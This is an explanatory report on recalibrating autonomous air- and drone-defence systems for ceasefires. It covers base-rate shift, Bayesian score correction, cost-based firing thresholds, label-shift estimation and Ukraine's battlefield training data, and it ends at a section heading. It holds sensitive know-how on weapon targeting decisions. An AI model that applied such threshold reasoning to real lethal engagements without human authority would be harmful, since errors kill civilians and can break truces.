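# Recalibrating autonomous defence systems for ceasefires and peacekeeping after use in war

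## What changes for an autonomous defence system when the fighting stops

Autonomous defence systems are weapons and warning systems whose software detects approaching objects, classifies each as a threat or not, and recommends or carries out a response. Armed forces build and tune most of them for war, when attacks are frequent and civilians keep away. During a ceasefire, attacks become rare, civilian and friendly traffic returns, and one wrong shot can restart the war. Recalibration means adjusting a system's scores or settings to these new conditions, with or without retraining the underlying model.

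Suppose a counter-drone battery stands outside a town near the front line on the first morning of a truce. Its computer estimates the probability that each object it detects is hostile. For months the crew has fired at something almost every night. Now a small propeller-driven aircraft flies in low from the other side, at about the speed of an attack drone, and the computer gives a 90% probability that it is hostile. That figure was about right the day before, but now the aircraft may belong to the truce observers or to a power company looking for broken lines. The software has not changed overnight, and an attacker would give the same radar echo.

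When the fighting stops, the base rate falls. This is the share of all observed objects that really are attacks in a given place and period. A score of 90% hostile depends on a threat prior, which is the share of attacks that a system or its operator assumes before looking at a particular object. While the prior matches the base rate, the scores can be well calibrated, meaning that 90% of the objects scored 90% hostile are hostile. If attacks become rare and the prior stays the same, the score overstates the danger by an amount that can be calculated with Bayes' rule. The crew can then make two kinds of error. A wrongful engagement is firing on an object that was not an attacker, whether friendly, civilian or neutral. Soldiers call it fratricide, or friendly fire, when the victim belongs to their own or allied forces. A missed attack is the failure to engage an object that was an attacker,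 which can still happen during a truce.

### Ceasefire, armistice and peacekeeping mission

A ceasefire is an agreement, or sometimes one side's declaration, to stop shooting. It may last hours or years, and it may cover only one area or one type of target. An armistice is a formal military agreement that ends active hostilities but leaves the political dispute open, usually with a demarcation line and a body to supervise it. The Korean armistice of 1953 still stands without a peace treaty. In a peacekeeping mission, outside troops, police or observers deploy to watch over such an agreement, normally with the consent of the parties. These three situations differ in the air and ground traffic near a battery, the rules of engagement (orders that state when and against whom force may be used) and the consequences of a mistake.

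| | Mix of objects | Typical rules of engagement | Cost of a wrong shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceasefire | Attacks stop or thin out; ambulances, repair crews and residents return within days; both armies keep flying reconnaissance drones | Self-defence and response to clear violations, with orders that may change within hours | The other side may treat it as a violation and resume fighting |
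| Armistice | Attacks are rare for years; farming and civil flights resume near the line | Standing rules tied to the demarcation line, often with a warning first | A diplomatic crisis, and pressure on the supervising body |
| Peacekeeping mission | Vehicles and aircraft of the former enemies, aid agencies, the press and the mission itself | Self-defence and defence of the mandate | The parties may withdraw the consent on which the mission depends |

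The wartime sky is crowded too. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) puts the number of Ukrainian drones in the air each day at over 9,000, so Ukrainian air defenders already have to pick attackers out of heavy friendly traffic. A truce changes the number of both attackers and friendly aircraft.

A ceasefire may change the threats a defence system faces less than the announcement suggests. On 11 October 2026 US President Donald Trump declared an immediate "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine. Two days later, according to Xinhua's *Russia says contacts continue on possible Ukraine energy truce, no progress yet* (2026), the Kremlin reported no new progress on such a truce, and the Russian defence ministry reported new strikes of its own and 604 Ukrainian drones intercepted overnight. A commander who had recalibrated a system on the day of the announcement would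 have prepared it for a lull that did not come. Even if both sides had kept the truce, it would have covered only energy sites, and drones bound for other targets would still have flown over the same air-defence batteries. *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* (Atalan, 2026) notes that earlier pauses repeatedly broke down and argues that a new one needs a narrow register of protected targets, independent satellite-based verification and graduated responses to violations.

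Verification of that kind would help air defenders as well as diplomats, because an independent count of violations is probably the best available estimate of the new base rate. The war was still going on in early December 2026, when *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reported a proposed format for talks that includes a working group on ceasefire monitoring.

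### The systems, and who decides to fire

Autonomous defence equipment ranges from missile batteries to forecasting software. Missile defence batteries such as the American Patriot, and ship defences such as the Aegis combat system and the Phalanx gun, can in some modes fire without a separate human command for each shot. Against drones, forces use automated guns, jammers that break a drone's radio link or satellite navigation, lasers that burn through its body, and interceptors, which are often small drones that chase other drones. Armed sentries are gun posts that watch a stretch of ground. Attack-forecasting software can influence where the other systems are placed and how alert their crews are. ArmyInform's *AI solutions against Shaheds, a "drone wall," and autonomous defense systems* (2026) describes some newer equipment: an autonomous anti-drone turret from the US firm Sentradel, an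 interceptor from Tytan, and an AI guidance system from Alta Ares with confirmed hits on Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers.

A weapon with a human "in the loop" waits for approval before it fires, while one with a human "on the loop" fires unless someone stops it in time. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody able to step in. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. It also relays a drone engineer's account of ten quadcopters that attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut two years earlier with no link to any operator. That account is the only public evidence of soldiers killed in this way.

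The value of the human check is disputed. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop idea is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under constant pressure to defer to the machine. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, takes a similar view of on-the-loop supervision in an April 2026 paper, and proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would include much of the equipment described here. During a truce, an operator who still expects an attack every night will tend to agree with a score based on the same expectation, so the human check adds little even with the extra seconds.

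### Five places where an expectation of attack can sit

In a machine-learning model, the expectation is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs match its labelled examples. If nine in ten of those examples were attackers, the scores for ambiguous objects lean towards "attacker", and engineers cannot trace the bias to a line of code. The remedy depends on what the truce has changed. In label shift, classes of object become more or less common, but each class still looks the same to the sensors. Engineers can correct for this without retraining by rescaling the scores, if they can estimate the new base rate. Rescaling does not help when unfamiliar kinds of harmless object appear, such as an observer mission's aircraft. Somebody then has to collect and label examples of them. ARI warns that a targeting model moved from one environment to another can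 produce outputs that are both confident and wrong, with no sign that an operator could reliably catch.

A decision threshold is the threat probability above which a system alerts, recommends fire or fires. Wartime commanders have reason to set it low, since a drone that gets through may hit a power station and a wasted interceptor costs comparatively little. Changing the threshold can take minutes, but every increase lets some real attackers through. If the model gives a survey drone a higher threat probability than a Shahed attack drone, any threshold high enough to spare the survey drone will also spare the Shahed.

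In older systems, expectations about what the system will encounter are built into hand-written classification criteria. ARI quotes a description of the software in Aegis and Patriot as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes". One such rule might class as a missile anything that dives steeply, exceeds a set speed and fails to answer IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded query). The rule contains no probability, but its author, with a particular war in mind, judged that few harmless objects would ever fit it. Engineers can read the rule and see why it fired. When the fighting stops, they need to rewrite the criteria and test them against peacetime traffic.

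Weapons control status is a standing order that sets how sure air defence units must be before firing. In US and NATO usage, "weapons free" allows fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at objects positively identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. Headquarters can change the status with one message, but the change can fail if the message doesn't reach every crew or if a crew leaves its equipment in an automatic mode that conflicts with the new status.

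After months of nightly raids, operators read an unknown blip as a raid, and a new order does not undo that habit. Practice on mostly harmless traffic, briefings on who now flies where, or a fresh crew may help.

It matters which of these places holds the outdated expectation, because corrections made in more than one place add up. If engineers rescale the scores for a low base rate and the battery commander separately raises the threshold for the same reason, the system discounts the threat twice and starts to miss attacks. If each assumes that the other has made the correction, the outdated expectation stays in place.

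### A model that forecasts attacks from past attacks

A current example of a learned expectation is "Model No. 13", which NATO and Ukraine presented in October 2026 to forecast Russian drone attacks. Ірта-fax's *Україна і НАТО розробили ШІ-моделі для прогнозування атак БпЛА* (2026) reports that NATO's Allied Command Transformation and the Ukrainian armed forces developed it to forecast drone use near the line of contact. According to the defence ministry, cited in Шподарева's *ШІ навчили прогнозувати атаки російських дронів* (2026), the model uses past data, weather and the current situation to predict the likely intensity of attacks, their areas and time windows, and the types of drone. The ministry says the developers have tested it on real data and that it is ready to go into the forces' situational-awareness systems. Шподарева's report gives no error rate and does not explain how the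 model weighs old data against new.

That weighting would largely determine what the model predicts after a truce. If the model relies mainly on a long history, the first clear, calm night after the ceasefire looks like many earlier nights when drones came, and the forecast stays high. If it relies mainly on the last few days, the forecast falls quickly and is then too low on the night the truce collapses. Developers could add the truce as an input, but most pauses in the war have failed. A model trained on them would learn that an announced truce makes little difference, which was true in October 2026 but would be badly wrong in a truce that held.

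Record-keeping could prolong the error if crews log everything they shoot at as an attack, because a wrongful engagement would then be recorded as another raid and raise the next forecast. No published account describes Model No. 13 feeding a weapon directly. It is more likely to influence firing through people, who would use its forecasts to place batteries and set alert levels.

Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a related project. Talia Beech, a technical adviser at the command, first built a model to study endangered bird populations. It now analyses the movements of Russian forces, and engineers are integrating it into DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Beech said the context had changed but the science had not. A ceasefire would change the context again, and the model's data would still reflect the patterns of an army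 at war.

### Who trains on Ukraine's battlefield data

Besides these two models, much more software now uses data from the war. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform built around 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA. The ministry lists the targets in the data as tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, and aerial targets including Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. The list contains no civilian objects. Vans and tractors may still appear in the frames as background, or as examples of what to ignore, but nobody outside the platform can tell how many. Airliners must be rare in the frames, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022.

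A detection system trained on this dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no figure for how many of the system's alerts are for something harmless, which matters more in a ceasefire than the share of targets it finds.

A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which the US company Palantir helped to create, is more directly related to air defence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 Ukrainian companies use the platform to train models on visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, chiefly for interceptor drones. The ministry also says that one firm in the Brave1 programme has technology that can automate 95% of the interception process.

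Foreign access to Ukraine's battlefield data has widened during 2026. In April Ukraine promised German partners data from DELTA, and in August it made Britain the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Another dataset, open to NATO and Ukrainian users, gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage (Zavadska, 2026, *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*). Britain has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine anonymises the data, releases them after a delay and does not let the companies download them. Developers submit their training and validation code and the platform runs it, a ministry official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War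 Data Trains AI*.

Those restrictions protect soldiers but complicate later recalibration. A company adapting its model to a quieter place cannot remove the wartime examples and use them alongside peacetime footage. Developers also told Euromaidan Press that the quality of battlefield data varies widely, and one of them said good labels matter more than a good model. Wartime annotators probably label harmless objects least carefully, though those labels would matter most in a truce.

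One system that uses Ukrainian data is already due to be deployed in a country at peace. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) announces a system that turns buried fibre-optic cable into an AI-enabled sensor. It will guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors" and may later be used at airports and prisons. The system has no weapon attached, and the announcement does not describe what the Ukrainian data contain. Still, most people who walk near a British base fence intend no harm, so the base rate of hostile intent there must be far lower than at a front line.

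### Which evidence exists

Nobody appears to have published a study that counts a machine-learning weapon system's errors during a war and again during the ceasefire that follows. The Ukrainian sources show that armed forces train models on wartime data and use them at the front, but not how those models behave in a lasting truce, because Ukraine has not had one.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Probability theory shows exactly how a falling base rate affects a score, assuming each class of object still looks the same. Experiments can isolate rarity as the cause of an error, but they usually use volunteers or public image collections instead of gun crews and radar tracks. Accident investigations deal with real weapons and deaths. However, most of the well-documented ones concern systems with hand-written rules, and investigators tended to find several causes, so an accident is evidence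 of learned bias only where they found such bias. Counter-drone units at airports and on peacekeeping bases work at roughly the relevant base rate, but they seldom shoot. Military manuals record what forces intend to do, which may differ from what crews did.

An army could test this directly by running a second copy of a battery's software in shadow mode, on live data with no weapon connected, through the last weeks of fighting and the first weeks of a truce, and then establishing what each object really was. If any army has done this, it has not published the result.

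## How a falling base rate turns good detectors into bad advisers

The first effect of a ceasefire on a detector is that a smaller share of its alarms are correct, and an army can calculate this without a shadow-mode trial. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 99% of attackers and 1% of harmless objects. During a bad month of the war, it tracks 10,000 objects, half of them attackers. It raises 4,950 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. During a month of truce, only one object in 10,000 is an attacker. The detector will very probably flag it, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless objects, so just under 1% of its alarms will be correct.

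Bayes' rule gives the general relation. The hit rate is the share of attackers that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that do.

share of alarms that are right = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

For the truce month, the probability that an alarm is correct is (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0098. The detector separates attackers from harmless objects exactly as well as it did during the war. False alarms have only doubled, because there are twice as many harmless objects, but the thousands of correct alarms that used to outnumber them have gone. A base rate of one in 10,000 is plausible for a truce, since friendly aircraft outnumbered hostile missiles by about 4,000 to one over Iraq in 2003, even during the war.

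Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same numbers for a medical test before turning to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In the paper's example, an installation writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. If it catches them all but its false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop responding at that point. So when attackers are rare, engineers gain much more from cutting false alarms than from catching the last few attackers.

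Medical laboratories saw this effect during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* examined 61 antibody tests. If 1% of the population had antibodies, more than half of the positive results from 49 of these tests could be false, within the range of uncertainty. *Averting Potential Misinterpretations and Diagnostic Misapplications of Misleading Laboratory Results* describes a test with 98% accuracy on hospital patients, 80% of whom had the disease. Among 1,000 patients, it gave 784 true positives and 4 false positives. Among 1,000 people from a population with 1% infected, the same test would give about 10 true positives and 20 false positives.

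A low base rate also makes the absence of an alarm more reliable. In the wartime month, one in 100 of the objects that set off no alarm was an attacker, compared with about one in a million in the truce. A detector can therefore still be very good for ruling out targets after its alarms have become a poor basis for firing.

### Correcting a score for the new base rate

Many systems give a probability instead of a simple alarm. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out how to rescale that probability under label shift, when only the class shares change. Engineers multiply the score for each class by that class's new share and divide it by the old share. Then they renormalise, which means dividing by the total so that the results add up to one. For an attacker score s, an old share b and a new share b′:

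corrected score = s × b′/b ÷ [s × b′/b + (1 − s) × (1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

An object scores 0.99 on a model trained in wartime, when half of all objects were attackers. The share of attackers has since fallen to 0.0001. The attacker term is 0.99 × 0.0001/0.5, or 0.000198, and the harmless term is 0.01 × 0.9999/0.5, or 0.019998. The corrected probability that the object is an attacker is the first term divided by the sum of both, about 0.0098, the same figure as for the alarms. Lenders have long used this formula to adapt predictions of loan default to a new default rate. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that statisticians knew a special case of it by 1979.

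The correction is easier to follow in odds. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of an attacker. If the prior odds were even during the war and are 1 to 9,999 in the truce, the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The correction multiplies every object's odds by the same factor, so it never changes their ranking.

Odds also show how little of a score may come from the sensors. The small aircraft that flew towards the town on the first morning of the truce had a score of 90%. If nine in ten objects there had been attackers during the war, a well-calibrated model would give 90% to any object it had no evidence about, and the corrected score would equal the new base rate. If only one in ten had been attackers, the same 90% would rest on sensor evidence of 81 to 1. An operator who sees "90% hostile" can't tell these cases apart without knowing the threat prior.

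### When a probability justifies firing

A corrected probability still doesn't say whether to fire, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let C_w be the cost of a wrongful engagement and C_m the cost of a missed attack, each compared with the right decision about the same object. If the threat probability is p, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_w, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when

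p > C_w/(C_w + C_m)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this decision threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A commander therefore does not need to put a price on a destroyed ambulance or power station, but does have to say how many missed attacks would be as bad as one wrongful engagement. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. For example, the crew uses up an interceptor whenever it fires, so the interceptor's price adds to the cost of a wrongful engagement and reduces the net cost of a missed attack, because holding fire saves the interceptor.

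Suppose that in war a missed attack is four times as bad as a wrongful engagement, which puts the threshold for engaging at 0.20. In the truce a wrongful engagement may restart the war, so the commander judges it five times as bad as a missed attack, and the threshold rises to 0.83. The table applies these invented ratios to two objects in the truce, one with a wartime score of 0.99 and one with much stronger evidence that it is hostile.

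| What the crew has adjusted | Threshold | Object with wartime score 0.99 | Object with wartime score 0.9999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.99, fire | 0.9999, fire |
| Costs only | 0.83 | 0.99, fire | 0.9999, fire |
| Probability only | 0.20 | 0.0098, hold | 0.50, fire |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.0098, hold | 0.50, hold |

After a truce, the commander needs to demand more certainty before firing, and the engineer needs to correct the system's estimate of the probability that an object is hostile. With only the first change, the battery still fires at an object that has a 1% chance of being hostile, and with only the second, it still fires at one that has a 50% chance.

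The base rate is a question of fact that truce observers and intelligence officers can help to answer. How to weigh missed attacks against false alarms is a political and military judgement. Adjusting for each can move the threshold in opposite directions. Once residents have left the shelters, a missed attack may kill more people than it would have in the war, which is a reason to lower the threshold even though attacks have become rarer.

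In principle, a single cut-off on the uncorrected score could account for both the rarity of attacks and the harm done by each kind of error. With the figures above, it would be about 0.99998. But readers could not tell how much of that number reflects rarity, so someone could easily correct for rarity again. The cut-off also requires the wartime scores to be accurate to the fifth decimal place, and checking that would take labelled records of several hundred thousand objects with such scores. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a score needs to be well calibrated only near the threshold when the base rate is known, but across a range when it is uncertain. For rare attacks, that range lies at the extreme end of the wartime scale, where wartime testing is least informative.

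Elkan recommends training a model on the data as they are and then calculating decisions explicitly from its probabilities, instead of changing the mix of training examples until the decisions look right. This also lets the crew reverse each adjustment separately, which is useful for a weapon that may have to go back to war footing overnight.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The correction formula requires the new base rate, but in the first days of a truce nobody has established what most of the objects were. The system still records a score for every object, and statisticians have methods for estimating the share of objects in each class from these unlabelled scores.

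Counting alarms does not work as a way to estimate the base rate. In the truce example, about 1.01% of objects set off an alarm, a hundred times the true base rate. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that such a count carries over any bias in the classifier. During the pandemic, *On the True Number of COVID-19 Infections* similarly warned health authorities against treating the share of positive tests as the share of infected people.

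A better method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class.

1. On labelled wartime data, engineers measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, here 99% and 1%.
2. During the truce they record the share of all objects that set off an alarm.
3. They look for the base rate that would produce this share. The alarm share must equal base rate × 0.99 + (1 − base rate) × 0.01, so the base rate is (alarm share − 0.01) ÷ 0.98.

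If 3% of objects set off an alarm, the estimated base rate is about 2%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) show in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that this method works even with a biased or badly calibrated classifier, as long as the classifier responds differently to different classes and every class present in the new setting appears in the training data. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes a "hard" version of the method, which uses only the classifier's decisions, from a "soft" one, which uses its full probabilities.

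Expectation-maximisation, usually shortened to EM, works from the scores themselves. Saerens and colleagues describe it as a loop.

1. Start with the wartime share of attackers as the first guess.
2. Correct every object's score with the formula above, using the current guess as the new share.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat the correction and the averaging, always starting from the original scores, until the guess stops moving.

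During the truce, a wartime model trained on equal shares of the two classes might score 100 objects, giving 26 of them 0.9 and 74 of them 0.1. The average score, 31%, is the first estimate of the base rate. The following rounds give 24%, 22% and 21%, and the estimate settles at 20%.

EM uses more information than the confusion-matrix method, but it depends on well-calibrated scores, and the scores from modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) therefore calibrated the scores on labelled data from the old setting before starting the loop. They also proved that the quantity EM maximises has no lesser peaks where the loop could get stuck, a possibility that Saerens and colleagues had left open.

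Neither method works well when attacks are very rare. The 10,000 objects tracked in the truce month produce about 100 false alarms, give or take about ten by chance, and the single attacker adds only one more alarm. The battery would have to track about a million objects to shrink the random error to the size of the base rate, which would take almost three years at 1,000 a day.

A second error comes from the false-alarm rate, and more data would not remove it. If the false-alarm rate in the truce is 1.1% instead of the assumed 1%, the confusion-matrix method gives a base rate eleven times too high. If it is 0.9%, the calculated base rate is negative. Alexandari and colleagues note that the usual practice is to set negative results to zero. In a weapon this would be dangerous, because a base rate of zero makes every corrected score zero and the system would never recommend firing. Saerens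 and colleagues got estimates that were too high even when the true base rate was 10%, far above anything expected in a truce. EM gave 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method gave 18.1%.

Part of the answer is to measure the false-alarm rate again in the field. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* used a similar method with data from Slovakia's mass testing. It put an upper limit on the test's false-positive rate by looking at counties with hardly any infections and assuming that every positive result there was false. An air-defence command could estimate a similar limit from the alarms in its quietest sector, if the traffic there resembles the traffic elsewhere.

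Labelled objects are even more useful. If observers identify 3,000 objects in a row and none is an attacker, engineers can be 95% confident that the base rate is below one in 1,000, as long as conditions stay the same. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) found in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that engineers need far fewer labelled examples from the new setting if they first calibrate the model on plentiful old data and then transfer it.

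A rough estimate of the new base rate is often good enough. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) found that correcting predictions usually still helped when the new class shares were known only approximately. In the running example, a base rate ten times too high would raise the first object's corrected score from 1% to 9%, and the crew would hold fire either way. For the object with a wartime score of 0.9999, the same error would raise the corrected score from 50% to 91%, crossing the truce threshold. Errors in the base rate therefore change decisions mainly about the objects that look most like attackers, which are also the ones a crew is most likely to fire at.

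### When the classes themselves change

All of this assumes label shift. Lipton and colleagues defend that assumption for recognition tasks because "objects cause sensory observations". A Shahed reflects radar the same way whether there is one that night or a hundred. But the assumption must also hold for the whole class of harmless objects, and the makeup of that class changes during a ceasefire.

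Suppose that light civil aircraft, which were absent from the wartime data, return and make up 5% of traffic, and that 30% of them set off an alarm. The overall false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%. The confusion-matrix method still uses 1%, so it counts the extra alarms as attackers and gives a base rate of about 1.5%, even if there are no attackers. An aircraft with a wartime score of 0.99 then gets a "corrected" score of about 60%. Recalibration would push the system towards shooting civilians because the alarms they set off would be counted as evidence of attackers.

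*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a partial remedy, which treats each class as a mixture of hidden subclasses and lets their shares change. This might help if the wartime data included a few light aircraft and these have since become common. It cannot account for a subclass missing from that data. Axelsson saw the same danger in hand-written detection rules, which may respond to harmless activity that their writers didn't know about.

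An opponent's behaviour can change too. Attack drones that used to come low and in groups might fly singly along a civil route, at the speed of a survey aircraft. The wartime hit rate would no longer apply to them, because the model would score them too low. An engineer who then lowered the scores because attacks are rare would make that error worse.

Wrong wartime labels cause an error that rescaling for a new base rate cannot correct. If crews logged whatever they shot at as an attack, a score of 0.99 means a 99% probability that a wartime crew would have logged the object as an attack, rather than a 99% probability that it was one. The recorded wartime share of attackers, which the rescaling formula needs, would also be too high.

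González and colleagues tested existing estimation methods under several kinds of change. Many were robust when only the class shares changed but not under other kinds of change, and none handled every kind they simulated. It therefore matters whether an army can tell which kind of change it faces.

One check for pure label shift, where only the class shares change, is whether the AUC ("area under the curve") has stayed the same. The AUC, a common measure of discriminating power, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless object, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pure label shift cannot change it, because each class keeps its own spread of scores and the correction preserves their order. Tasche shows how to calculate an "implied" AUC without labels, from the corrected scores and how often each occurs. If it differs from the old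 AUC, something other than the class shares has changed.

In Tasche's worked example, a score has 17 grades and the base rate rises from 1% to 5%. Tasche chose a new distribution of scores that no mixture of the two old classes could produce. The label-shift formula then gave an average probability of 6% instead of the correct 5%, and the implied AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.93. If a battery's discriminating power appears to improve like that on the first day of a truce, with the same radar and the same model, the engineers should distrust the correction.

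A change in AUC rules out label shift, but a constant AUC doesn't establish it, since several changes may cancel out. A constant AUC also doesn't mean that the scores are safe to use. The detector in the opening example has the same AUC in war and in truce, but the share of its alarms that are right falls from 99% to 1%. Tasche also stresses that many different corrections can match the same new base rate, so matching it doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

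### Whether wartime data are to blame

A model's threat prior may be too high for reasons unrelated to war. Engineers often balance their training sets so that each class has about the same number of examples. Lipton and colleagues describe this as common for vision systems, and Flores and colleagues describe it as a deliberate choice for many medical scores. A counter-drone model trained in peacetime on 10,000 pictures of drones and 10,000 of birds has a prior of 50%. At a quiet airfield, it would overstate the threat just as much as a model from the front.

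The correction formula works if engineers balanced the set by discarding examples of the common class, because the remaining examples still look like their class, but it fails if they generated artificial examples of the rare class. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found this for SMOTE, a widely used technique that creates synthetic examples from real ones and so changes what the class looks like as well as its share. In its tests SMOTE did less harm to calibration than discarding examples did, but the formula could not undo that harm. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites earlier clinical research in which balancing made models overestimate the rare outcome, and standard recalibration did not fully correct them. These results come from tree-based models and medical risk scores, so they suggest a similar risk for radar and camera classifiers but do not establish it.

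The old share in the formula must be the share of attackers in the training set after any balancing, not their share at the front. Suppose attackers made up 90% of the objects at the front, but the engineers trained the detector on equal numbers of attackers and non-attackers. Entering 90% as the old share would turn a wartime score of 0.99 into 0.11%, when the right answer is 0.98%. An estimate nine times too low makes missed attacks more likely. None of the published descriptions of Ukraine's training platforms gives the class shares, so outsiders cannot tell which number to use.

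Conflict data are therefore only one possible source of an inflated prior, and probably not the hardest to correct. They also leave out harmless objects and contain labels that nobody checked. These defects are harder to fix than the inflated prior, and balancing the classes fixes neither.

### An opponent who chooses when to attack

Most of the theory comes from medicine and banking, where no one plans the rare event. An army across a ceasefire line chooses when to attack, and it may wait until the defenders no longer expect one. Thirty quiet nights might mean that the truce is holding, or that the other side is stockpiling drones. If the opponent knows that the defenders lower their threat prior after a month of calm, that correction gives it a reason to attack in the fifth week.

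The classic answer is the minimax rule, which Saerens and colleagues mention as a way to avoid estimating the base rate. It picks the threshold that minimises the expected loss under the least favourable class shares. Where the detector can trade one error smoothly for the other, this threshold makes C_w × false-alarm rate equal to C_m × miss rate. The expected loss per object is then the same for attackers and harmless objects, so the opponent gains nothing by changing how often it attacks.

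This protection can lead to many wrongful engagements in a truce. If a wrongful engagement and a missed attack are equally bad, the example detector already satisfies the rule, since both of its error rates are 1%, and it would fire on 100 of every 10,000 harmless objects. If a wrongful engagement is five times as bad, the rule might shift the false-alarm rate to about 0.4% and the miss rate to about 2%. That still leaves 40 wrongful engagements, any one of which could end the truce. Minimax also depends on accurate estimates of how bad each error is. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* deals with the case in which those estimates are uncertain as well, which is realistic when nobody knows how the other side would react to a wrong shot.

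A less extreme approach is to set upper and lower limits on the base rate. Flores and colleagues evaluate medical scores across a plausible range of class shares, and a battery could evaluate its decisions the same way. Suppose the commander believes that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 objects is an attacker. The object with a wartime score of 0.99 then has a threat probability between 1% and 50%. Even 50% is below the truce threshold of 83%, so the crew holds fire. For the object with a score of 0.9999, the range is 50% to 99%, which includes the threshold, so the crew needs more evidence to decide.

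Getting more evidence takes time, but a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs 200 seconds to cover ten kilometres, which may be enough for an IFF query, a camera image or a call to the observers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a similar dilemma on computer networks, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies between the two. At a base rate of one in 10,000, one alarm from the example detector puts the probability of a threat at 1%. A second alarm from an independent sensor of the same quality raises it to about 50%, and a third to 99%. The sensors have to be independent, because two radars that both mistake a crop-sprayer for a Shahed are little better than one.

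Some systems could also report a set of possible classes ("attacker", "harmless" or "either") instead of a single probability. Engineers construct these sets to contain the true class with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this guarantee fails when class shares change, and that reweighting with estimated shares largely restores it. When attacks are rare, an overall guarantee gives little protection, because a system could label every attacker "harmless" and still be right about 95% of all objects. The paper also considers a separate guarantee for each class. This suits situations where an opponent controls the base rate, since it holds whatever the shares are, provided that attackers still look the same.

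The objection does not justify using the uncorrected wartime score. An object with a score of 0.99 would pass the truce threshold only if about one object in 21 were an attacker. An opponent can reach that proportion for the few minutes of a raid, but not as an average over months in which civilian traffic has returned. The defenders need to raise the assumed base rate sharply when there are signs of an attack, such as detected launches or a first confirmed hit, and can keep it low the rest of the time. An opponent looking for a pretext to end the truce may also want them to fire. It could send an unarmed aircraft on the course of an attack drone, and a battery that still assumes wartime odds would be the most likely to shoot at it.

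## What experiments show about people and models when threats become rare

An engineer can use a formula to lower a model's threat prior, but no one can adjust a gunner's judgement that way. Psychologists have measured how people's judgement shifts when what they are looking for becomes rare, and computer scientists have measured how the same change affects models' performance. None of the experiments described here used a live weapon.

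### A wider idea of what counts as a threat

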